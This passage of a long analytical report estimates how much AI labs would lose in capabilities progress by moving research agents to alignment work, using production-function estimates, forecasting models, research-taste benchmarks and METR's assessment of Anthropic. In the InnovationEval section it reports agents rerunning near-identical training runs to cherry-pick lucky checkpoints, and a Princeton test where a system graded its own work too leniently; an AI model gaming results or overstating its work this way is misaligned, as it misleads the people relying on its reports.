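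A deeper problem is the assumption that labs can buy as much of either input as they like at the going price, and choose the cheapest mix. One critic of the paper guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. With those returns, a lab minimising its costs should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on experiment compute. The critic put the actual ratio at a little over a quarter, so the predicted ratio is about nine times the actual one. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would make it three to four times the actual one. The guessed returns may be wrong. But chips have been scarce, hiring takes time, and big buyers negotiate discounts, so the prices in the data may not be the ones that guided the labs' decisions.

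The compute version also doesn't account for better algorithms, which make experiments cheaper even when chip prices stay the same. The effective price of compute therefore fell faster than the data show, and correcting for this would bring the 2.58 estimate closer to 1, though not below it. The near-frontier version doesn't have this problem, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion.

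σ may not have stayed constant, either. The compute version gives 1.49 for 2020 onwards, against 2.58 for the whole period, which could mean that chips and people have become harder to swap as models have grown. With a standard error of 0.67 it could also be noise. All the data come from before labs had large numbers of research agents, and they treat employees as identical, with no allowance for how fast or how well anyone thinks. If σ falls as labor becomes abundant, a lab might gain a lot from its first wave of agents and little from later ones.

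Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the compute version in particular. If it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it falls from 2.58 to about zero. The point is fair but not decisive, because adding a variable to a wrong model can make the estimate worse.

There is also good reason to doubt that σ is zero. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If those experiments were essential and labor couldn't replace them, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Researchers must have been getting useful results from smaller tests, or from something other than tests. So chips probably limit progress less rigidly than a σ of zero implies, but the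 data from the four labs can't show whether σ is 0.5, 0.9 or above 1.

### An estimate borrowed from factories

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI labs, researchers usually borrowed an estimate from manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that there was no good estimate for AI research, but argued that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy and should inform a guess.

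Epoch AI also pointed out that, among the fields of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest algorithmic progress, each at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI acknowledged, it doesn't show that they complement labor. A Cobb–Douglas function would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI's other argument was that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated a good part of research without any dramatic acceleration. That was reasonable at the time, but the argument is weaker now, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

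Forethought has several objections to using the manufacturing figure besides the narrow range of labor-to-capital ratios behind it. Most such estimates measure how output changes within about a year of a change in labor, and estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Most also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. Researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

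Economists' estimates of ρ across the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on labor and compute, these imply that unlimited labor could make AI research between 2 and 100 times as fast on the same chips. Forethought considers nearly all of these maximum speedups implausibly low, so it prefers a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ. It bases that range on its own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements of labs.

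These objections are to using factory data to predict an intelligence explosion, and some are much weaker when the question is what a lab loses by diverting agents. Diverting agents changes their number but not their intelligence or speed, so an estimate based on the number of workers measures the right kind of change. A lab that wants to know its losses over the next few months also needs a short-run estimate. The narrow range of the data is less of a problem for a 20% cut than for a millionfold increase, though it is still a problem if agents have already pushed the ratio of labor to chips far outside that range. The objection that factories are unlike AI labs is as serious as before. On balance, the figure of 0.7 is weak evidence, but it is better evidence about the effects of diverting agents than about an intelligence explosion.

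Even an exact value of σ would leave the size of the capability slowdown uncertain, because a CES function also depends on the labor exponent before AI added any labor. Equal weights set this starting exponent at 0.5, but it was lower if labs were already short of chips and higher if they were short of good researchers. With a ρ of −0.4, roughly the manufacturing figure, unlimited labor could make research at most 2.4 times as fast if the starting exponent was 0.3, and 20 times as fast if it was 0.7. For a lab with ten times its starting labor, diverting a fifth of that labor would slow algorithmic progress by about 3% with the lower exponent and 10% with the higher one. This difference is as large as any that results from plausible disagreements about σ.

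### Models built on judgement

Forecasters who need an estimate have mostly relied on judgement. The simplest choice is Redwood Research's Cobb–Douglas function, with exponents of 0.55 for serial labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. Redwood Research thinks this is closer to the truth than a CES function with a low ceiling.

The AI Futures Project's model adds more parts to a CES function. Its median value of ρ is about −0.15, and its plausible range includes zero, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model first converts the number of coders into serial labor by taking the square root, so four times as many coders count as twice the labor. It also discounts extra chips, but less heavily. The CES function combines the two into a rate of experimentation, which the model then multiplies by research taste, meaning skill at choosing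 what to try. Because taste is applied outside the CES function, a shortage of chips doesn't limit the gains from better taste.

The original version of the model had a wide 90% interval, 2 to 201, for how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labor. At the low end, a lab could divert a large share of its coding agents with almost no slowdown in research. At the high end, the slowdown would be close to the Cobb–Douglas figure until labor had grown enormously.

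The latest full revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), appeared in August and mainly changed other things. The model now relies most on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs, instead of on the length of the tasks AI can complete. It also simulates the training runs a lab needs before better algorithms produce a better model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Two of the forecasters who use the model have also raised their estimates of how quickly AI gains research taste.

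In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They have kept this version of the model for now, but use only the simulated futures that match the new estimate. They are also looking for the source of the error, but have reached no firm conclusion. The model may underestimate how much extra labor contributes to research, in which case diverting agents would slow capability progress more than the model implies. Alternatively, agents may supply more labor than the model assumed. That would not increase the percentage slowdown from diverting agents, and would reduce it under a CES function with ρ below zero.

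METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. It uses a Cobb–Douglas function that gives labor between 12% and 35% of the total weight and the rest, about two-thirds or more, to compute. These weights are educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around, and the whole exercise took about 15 hours. Labor and compute both grow quickly in METR's simulations, so this split hardly affects the predicted date at which AI automates AI research. But it directly affects how much capability progress is lost by moving AI research agents to alignment work.

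METR also explains its choice of Cobb–Douglas, which the AI Futures Project had rejected because it allows infinitely fast progress if compute is unlimited and labor stays fixed. METR doesn't find this so implausible, and adds that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over its forecast period, too little to affect the results much. A change of that size also has a modest effect on how much diverting labor to alignment slows progress. At a ρ of −0.15 with equal weights, diverting a fifth of the labor slows algorithmic progress by 8.9% when labor has grown tenfold relative to compute and by 7.3% when it has grown a hundredfold. Under Cobb–Douglas, the slowdown is 10.6% in both cases.

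Spending data also suggest a weight of about two-thirds for compute. If a lab buys labor and compute until the last dollar spent on each is equally productive, then under Cobb–Douglas each exponent equals that input's share of spending. OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 gives compute a share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. The midpoint is 67%, which makes the labor exponent about 0.33. The method assumes that labs buy the best mix of inputs. If the critic guessed the returns correctly, the mismatch between returns and spending at Anthropic shows that they don't.

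Comparing these models with the estimates of how much labor it takes to double the overall pace of AI progress requires putting them all on one scale. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to go 2.5 times as fast. If that takes X times as much labor, the labor exponent a is ln(2.5)/ln(X), and a 20% cut in labor slows algorithmic progress by 1 − 0.8^a. Most of the numbers in the table were calculated this way and do not appear in the sources.

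| Source | Labor needed to double overall progress | Labor exponent | Slowdown from diverting 20% of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, best guess | 5.3 times | 0.55 | 12% |
| Redwood Research, plausible range | 3.7 to 21 times | 0.7 to 0.3 | 14% to 6% |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | 8 times | 0.44 | 9% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2024 | 16 times | 0.33 | 7% |
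| Anthropic's document on Mythos | 40 times | 0.25 | 5% |
| METR's simpler model | 14 to about 2,000 times | 0.35 to 0.12 | 8% to 3% |

The estimates in the table are closer than they look, because the sources don't all measure labor in the same way. The 5.3 and the 8 are serial labor accelerations. METR's exponent applies to parallel labor, and so does the one based on spending, since a bigger salary budget mostly buys more people. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, making everyone 5.3 times as fast is equivalent to having 28 times as many workers, and making everyone 8 times as fast is equivalent to having 64 times as many. Converting the two accelerations to parallel labor therefore halves their exponents, to about 0.27 and 0.22, which are near the middle of METR's range, about 0.24.

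Moving agents to alignment work mostly removes parallel labor, so these smaller exponents are the relevant ones. They imply that moving a fifth of a lab's agents would reduce algorithmic progress by 5% to 6%. The agreement between these estimates is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the forecasters borrow from one another and the square-root rule is itself a judgement.

The 40 is the hardest figure to interpret, because it is ten times the result of Anthropic's staff survey. If the survey measured something like parallel labor, 40 fits well between 28 and 64. But Redwood Research estimated that Mythos actually accelerated serial labor by a factor of only about 1.55. Ten times that is 15.5, which gives a labor exponent of 0.33 and a slowdown of 7%. Redwood Research also suggests that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double when the same loosely worded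 survey returned 40. In that case, the 40 is very weak evidence about the labor exponent.

Someone who takes the 40 at face value could also read it as evidence of a ceiling. A CES function with equal weights gives a 2.5-fold speed-up at 40 times the labor if ρ is about −0.67. Diverting a fifth of the labor would then slow algorithmic progress by 6.5% at the fourfold gain that staff reported, but by only 2% once labor had reached 40 times its starting level. The smaller loss would make it easier for a lab to justify diverting agents, but the same ρ would also mean that no amount of labor could make algorithmic progress more than 2.8 times as fast on the same chips. Forethought considers even a tenfold ceiling too low to believe.

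## Whether better research judgement gets more from the same experiments

Estimates of how well labor replaces experiment compute usually measure compute in chip-hours, but some researchers learn much more from a chip-hour than others do. The strongest objection to the claim that extra labor adds little is that skilled researchers, human or AI, could get more results from the same chips.

Researchers with better judgement can choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, catch bugs before a run starts, and learn from a small run what others would learn from a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has chip time for 100 medium-sized tests a month. Bugs ruin 20 of them, 40 try ideas a good researcher would have known were hopeless, and the other 40 are informative. Without the waste, the lab could run 100 informative tests, or 2.5 times as many. Any further gain would have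 to come from tests that are shorter, smaller, or have more useful results.

In the CES function, this skill, or research taste, can appear as a multiplier, t, on experiment compute:

Y = [0.5 × (tK)^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Doubling t then has the same effect as doubling the chips for experiments. Take the lab with a hundred times its starting labor and a ρ of −0.4, which makes algorithmic progress 3.92 times as fast as at the start. Doubling its labor again raises this to 4.26, a gain of 9%. Doubling t raises it to 7.04, a gain of 80%, and also doubles the ceiling, from about 6 to about 11. So the more tightly chips limit progress, the more good judgement is worth and the less ordinary labor is worth. (Forethought treats savings of this kind as a reason to put ρ close to 0, so anyone who accepts its range for ρ shouldn't add a large t as well.)

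### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Skeptics reply that the extra experiments are too small, because tests far below the size of the lab's next big model are an unreliable guide to it. On this view, the number of near-frontier experiments limits progress, and better algorithms don't raise that number because the lab uses those algorithms in its largest runs too.

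Forethought replies that a lab may be able to extrapolate from tests that use a shrinking fraction of its compute. It also argues that algorithmic progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

The historical reply is good evidence against a strict version of the skeptics' view, but it doesn't rule out a milder one. Near-frontier experiments became scarcer as a share of compute, but they also became much larger in absolute terms, which may be what mattered. Nobody could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because models that small are too weak to show whether the training works. For some ideas, tests below a minimum size give no information, however good the researchers' judgement is.

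One drastic alternative is for a lab to settle for a smaller final model and run many tests close to that size. One advocate estimated that using about a thousand times less compute to train the final model would set a lab back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might recover if research went fast enough. A lab with a rival a few months behind seems unlikely to take that risk.

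The compute used for past discoveries gives some idea of how often research needs large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter used negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. Testing a new way of splitting a model across thousands of chips, for example, requires a large cluster.

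Among innovations that did need substantial compute, the compute they needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over much of the same period, so the typical experiment shrank by about 40–50% a year relative to the largest training runs. That fits Forethought's view that researchers can work with experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of frontier scale.

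But Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea. The count leaves out failed attempts and, in most cases, the later large tests that persuaded a lab to trust the idea. It also leaves out everything closed labs keep secret and all training after the initial phase. The figures show that researchers can often find a good idea with little compute, but they are much weaker evidence of how much compute a lab needs to tell good ideas from bad ones.

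### Gains that grow with scale

A small test is most useful when an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked whether past improvements did this. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced.

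To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, of which frontier models have vastly more). The Transformer's advantage grew with size, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Using more training data relative to the size of the model gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, the many small improvements since 2017 seemed to help about equally at every size.

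This gives the skeptics some support, since a lab that tested only small models would have badly underestimated its two most valuable changes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) came to a similar conclusion. In its experiments, methods that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, and its review of past advances found that the most important ones tended to depend on scale.

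Although small tests underestimated the Transformer's advantage, an eightfold advantage is still hard to overlook, and a researcher who compared several sizes could have seen it growing. The second change is a better example of small tests misleading researchers. The earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong partly because the models tested were too small, but also because some parameters were left out of the count and the training schedule was poorly chosen. A more careful analysis of similar small experiments might have caught part of the error.

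The results of Gundlach and colleagues also weaken Forethought's historical argument. If the benefit of the Transformer grows with compute, a lab can record steady algorithmic progress without discovering anything. In their example, a lab trains ever larger models of one unchanging design, and its algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. So continued gains from the Transformer, a 2017 discovery, may partly explain why algorithmic progress held up while near-frontier experiments grew scarcer.

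In the short run, this would be reassuring for a lab thinking of diverting agents, because progress that comes from using old ideas at a larger scale continues whether or not the agents stay. But the lab would also delay the next discovery as large as the Transformer, and that loss might not show up for years. The evidence for this is fairly thin. It extrapolates from tiny models to budgets many thousands of times larger, and the experiments leave out better data, reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have contributed much of the progress since 2023.

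### The slow company and the lab with an abacus

Two thought experiments appeal to intuition about how much labor matters when compute is fixed. The first, from 2025, compares three companies that each use a total of 10 million H100-years of compute.

| Company | Researchers | Time | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800, of median quality | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 4,000, like those at today's labs | 1 year | 10 million |
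| Automated | 200,000, each as good as the world's best 100 | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a lab whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people, so they get fifty years of working time in one calendar year. Most people feel that the slow company would achieve far less than the normal one, even with the same compute. The argument is that the automated company should then achieve far more than the normal one, because it would be a strange coincidence if extra labor stopped helping at exactly the ratio of people to chips that labs have today.

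The thought experiment shows that labor matters a great deal when it is very scarce. It doesn't show that the gains from adding labor are as large as the losses from removing it, which depends on σ. The next table applies the report's three production functions to the difference in working time alone, ignoring differences in headcount and skill.

| Function | Slow company's progress, relative to normal | Automated company's progress, relative to normal |
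|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 0.07 | 3.5 |

A stronger bottleneck makes the slow company do worse and the automated company gain less. So the intuition that the slow company would be hopeless is at least as easy to explain with a tight limit on compute as without one.

The comparison also makes the slow company look worse than it should, for reasons unrelated to labor in general. The company can't complete an ordinary large training run in a week, and splitting the run across fifty times as many chips wouldn't make it fifty times as fast. A fairer version gives the company chips that are each fifty times as fast. Its methods also put it at a disadvantage, because today's labs developed them for today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always had enormous compute and little staff time would have automated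 much more of its testing. The automated company would have the same problem with its methods at first. The people who devised the comparison point out that AI research has adapted to a ten-million-fold increase in compute since 2012, though it had over a decade to do so.

In the second thought experiment, a lab keeps all its researchers but must compute by abacus. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. With 4,000 employees each doing one operation a second without a break, the lab would need more than 300 million years to repeat them, so labor can't replace all of a lab's compute.

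This rules out some production functions, but not the ones in dispute. With equal weights, the σ of 2.58 that Whitfill and Wu found in one of their analyses would let a lab with no compute progress at about a third of its normal pace. That is absurd, so chips and people can't be such good substitutes over the whole range, even if they were over the range in the data. But the Cobb–Douglas function also gives zero progress with zero compute, and it puts no ceiling on what labor can achieve. Someone can therefore accept the abacus argument and still think that more agents would speed up research a lot. The argument shows what happens when compute nearly vanishes, whereas a lab deciding whether to divert agents has plenty of chips and needs to know the effect of a modest change in labor.

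Guesses by people who do the work may be more useful. In interviews published in 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that AI had multiplied their company's research labor by 900 while compute stayed the same. The researchers expected compute to become the bottleneck but guessed that progress would still be 2 to 20 times as fast, because the extra labor could go into better ideas and smaller experiments. Under Cobb–Douglas, those guesses correspond to labor exponents of 0.10 and 0.44, so diverting a fifth of the labor would slow progress by 2% to 9%. The guesses can't narrow the range much further, because they come from only five people, who were imagining a hypothetical situation and hadn't yet worked with today's agents.

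### TasteVal: agents that choose the experiments

Researchers can now test actual agents. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, separately from how well it codes. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second AI system, which is the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The researcher then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

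The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published another task that they didn't use. It gives the researcher about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from which they have to select 500 million to train a small model that predicts text well in all nine.

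Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions as the models, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the chip time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same result. A model that matches in 20 hours what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2.

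Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months. In the production function above, Opus 5.5's score would be equivalent to having more than twice as many chips for experiments, at least on tasks like these.

The tasks are very different from frontier research, though, because each needs only one chip, gives quick feedback and has a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The benchmark measures how quickly a model reaches the expert's result, which is only part of what a lab wants. The quality of models' final results has improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration.

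The experts were still better at some things. The strongest ones began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped early to abandon an idea.

None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Nearly all either tuned a known recipe or combined published parts. None of the human submissions contained anything new either, so forty hours on one chip may not leave much room for invention.

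One of the smaller experiments comes closest to testing whether labor can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting. It began to write down numerical predictions and to decide in advance when it would stop a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain isn't certain. The total cost of a run rose by 53%. The 40-hour budget leaves out the chips used for this thinking. At the prices Jaffe and Sherburn use, 40 hours of experiments cost $100 and an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, so most of the money went on the AI systems.

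### Harder tests with more room to go wrong

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with a new method. In InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. The comparison was a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which human researchers trained a model to teach itself from its own mistakes.

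GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its method's slower training, and 35% on the most generous reading. Its method seems to have been largely copied from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the ones that happened to score well, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is very poor research judgement, because it uses up experiment compute and the agent learns nothing from it.

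Owen and Bye found that newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the agents had trouble both finding ideas and making a good idea work.

InnovationEval has only one task so far, and its standard is harsh. It compares agents with a published success rather than with researchers who started from nothing with the same 3,000 hours, most of whom would presumably have failed too. The two main agents tested are also older than Opus 5.5. The result doesn't contradict TasteVal, in which the experts didn't invent anything either. It suggests that agents have good judgement when a quick score shows whether they are on the right track, but still poor judgement otherwise.

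A test at Princeton University supports the same conclusion. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The papers' own authors graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on the engineering, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and judged its own work too leniently. It left much of its time and compute unused, so compute was not the limit for that system, at least, and a hundred more copies with the same weaknesses probably wouldn't have helped much.

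Choosing a problem is even harder to test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals, which models generated from the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as people at predicting broad directions and much worse at specific approaches. This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because a proposal that differs from what researchers went on to do can still be a better idea.

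### Which agents a lab can spare

The objection about judgement is right that some research labor can substitute for chips, but this is much more true of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them than of carrying them out. Moving a given number of agents to alignment work could therefore slow capabilities progress by very different amounts, depending on what those agents were doing before.

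The lab with a hundred times its starting labor and a ρ of −0.4 slows its algorithmic progress by 3.1% if it diverts a fifth of its labor and its judgement stays as good as before. If the diversion also makes its choice of experiments 10% less efficient (t = 0.9), the slowdown is 11.5%. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, the same loss of judgement raises the slowdown from 10.6% to 15.1%. The lab that is shortest of chips therefore has the most to gain from diverting routine agents, but its slowdown also grows by the largest proportion if it diverts agents it needs for choosing experiments.

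Moving human researchers to alignment work would be a hard choice, because a lab has only a few people with excellent judgement. But a lab can copy agents, so if it moves some copies of a model to alignment research, the remaining copies can judge experiments just as well as before. Their choices get worse only if less thinking goes into each one, and the lab can guard against that by taking agents from routine work first. Thinking harder about a near-frontier experiment takes little compute compared with running it, so the lab should take agents from those decisions last.

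Alignment research may need good judgement even more than capabilities research does. In Anthropic's trial in April, the agents made rapid progress on an alignment problem after people had chosen it and written a rule for scoring the answers. Many alignment problems have no such rule. Anthropic has built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, in which the task is to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judgement is hard for agents to learn, and for a lab to check, when experts disagree this often.

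Copying the agents doesn't solve that problem, because the copies have the same weaknesses. For now, people have to supply the missing judgement, and a lab can't copy people. A lab that moved only routine agents might lose little capabilities progress but also get little alignment research. If it also moved some of its best researchers to direct the agents, the alignment work would probably be much better, but the capability cost would be closer to the 11.5% in the example than to the 3.1%.

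## What the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI shows about extra research labor

Over the past year, Anthropic and OpenAI have added a lot of research labor in the form of AI agents. If extra labor contributed little to capabilities progress, their models shouldn't have started to improve much faster. Anthropic's did, and if nothing else changed at the same time, the size of the acceleration shows roughly how much the extra labor contributed.

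### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

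Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

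That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. However, Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump when Mythos arrived with no lasting change of pace, a possibility that the public models alone leave open.

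The doubling surprised some people who had thought hard about the question, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at just below two times in the private version of its August risk report, and thought this figure was more likely too high than too low.

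METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain than the doubling. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. For estimating the capability cost of moving AI agents to alignment work, the split between AI and hiring matters less than whether extra chips caused the acceleration, because new employees are research labor too. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but that doesn't settle whether experiment compute did.

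The evidence that Anthropic redacted might have helped here. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks among the evidence METR saw but couldn't describe. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

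### What limits Anthropic's researchers now

One Anthropic researcher told METR that researchers there try far more ideas than they used to. Brinsa reports that coding a single idea once took them a day or two, so they skipped some experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, includes two more remarks from the interviews. One researcher said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

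If that is typical, Anthropic already has so much coding labor that more would add little, and the first premise of the argument for diversion holds for that kind of labor. But the researcher lists ideas as well as chips among the things now in short supply. Ideas come from research labor, so agents that could supply good ones would still speed up progress.

METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Both statements can be true, because a researcher can be short of chips today while the lab adds chips fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli reads METR's statement this way. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

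On that reading, METR's forecast is little evidence about how moving research agents to alignment work would affect capabilities. The first premise concerns how much extra labor adds when the stock of chips is fixed, and a lab whose stock keeps growing may never observe that. METR may instead have meant that researchers could do much more with the chips they have, which would count against the premise. The redactions make it impossible to tell which it meant.

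### From a doubled pace to ten times the labor

Cotra's estimate of how much labor must lie behind the doubling has three steps. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.)

The first step goes from overall progress to algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms supply a share s of progress at the old pace, and AI makes algorithmic progress x times as fast while training compute grows as before. The overall pace is then

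s × x + (1 − s)

For this to equal 2, x must be 1 + 1/s. So x is 2.5 if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress and 3 if they supply half. Cotra starts from the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3.

The second step squares this range to get the labor needed, 4 to 9 times the old level, because Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weight and assumes that compute stays on its old path.

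The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, research staff and chip supply grew fast enough to keep progress steady anyway. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

An invented figure shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a lab at the old pace needed its combined research input, which is labor and compute as weighted by the production function, to grow by 50% a year. At 2.5 times the pace, that input has to grow by a factor of 1.5^2.5, or 2.76, each year. Hiring and new chips still supply a factor of 1.5, so AI has to supply the remaining 1.84. If labor and compute have equal weights, that takes 3.4 times as much labor each year, or 1.5 times as much every four months. If reaching the new pace took 6.25 times the lab's old labor,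 maintaining it takes 9.4 times after four months and 21 times after a year. Cotra estimates about 10 times for a lab that has been accelerating for several months, and calls this very uncertain.

She also notes that her 10 is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, though the match is weak evidence. The 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. In one METR experiment, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

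Cotra's figure of 10 also depends on the assumption of equal weights. With the exponents Redwood Research considers plausible, the labor needed ranges from 3.7 to 21 times the old level, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Her calculation assumes that the exponent is near 0.5, so it can't be evidence for that value. The poll is the only independent number in the comparison.

### A lower estimate from code

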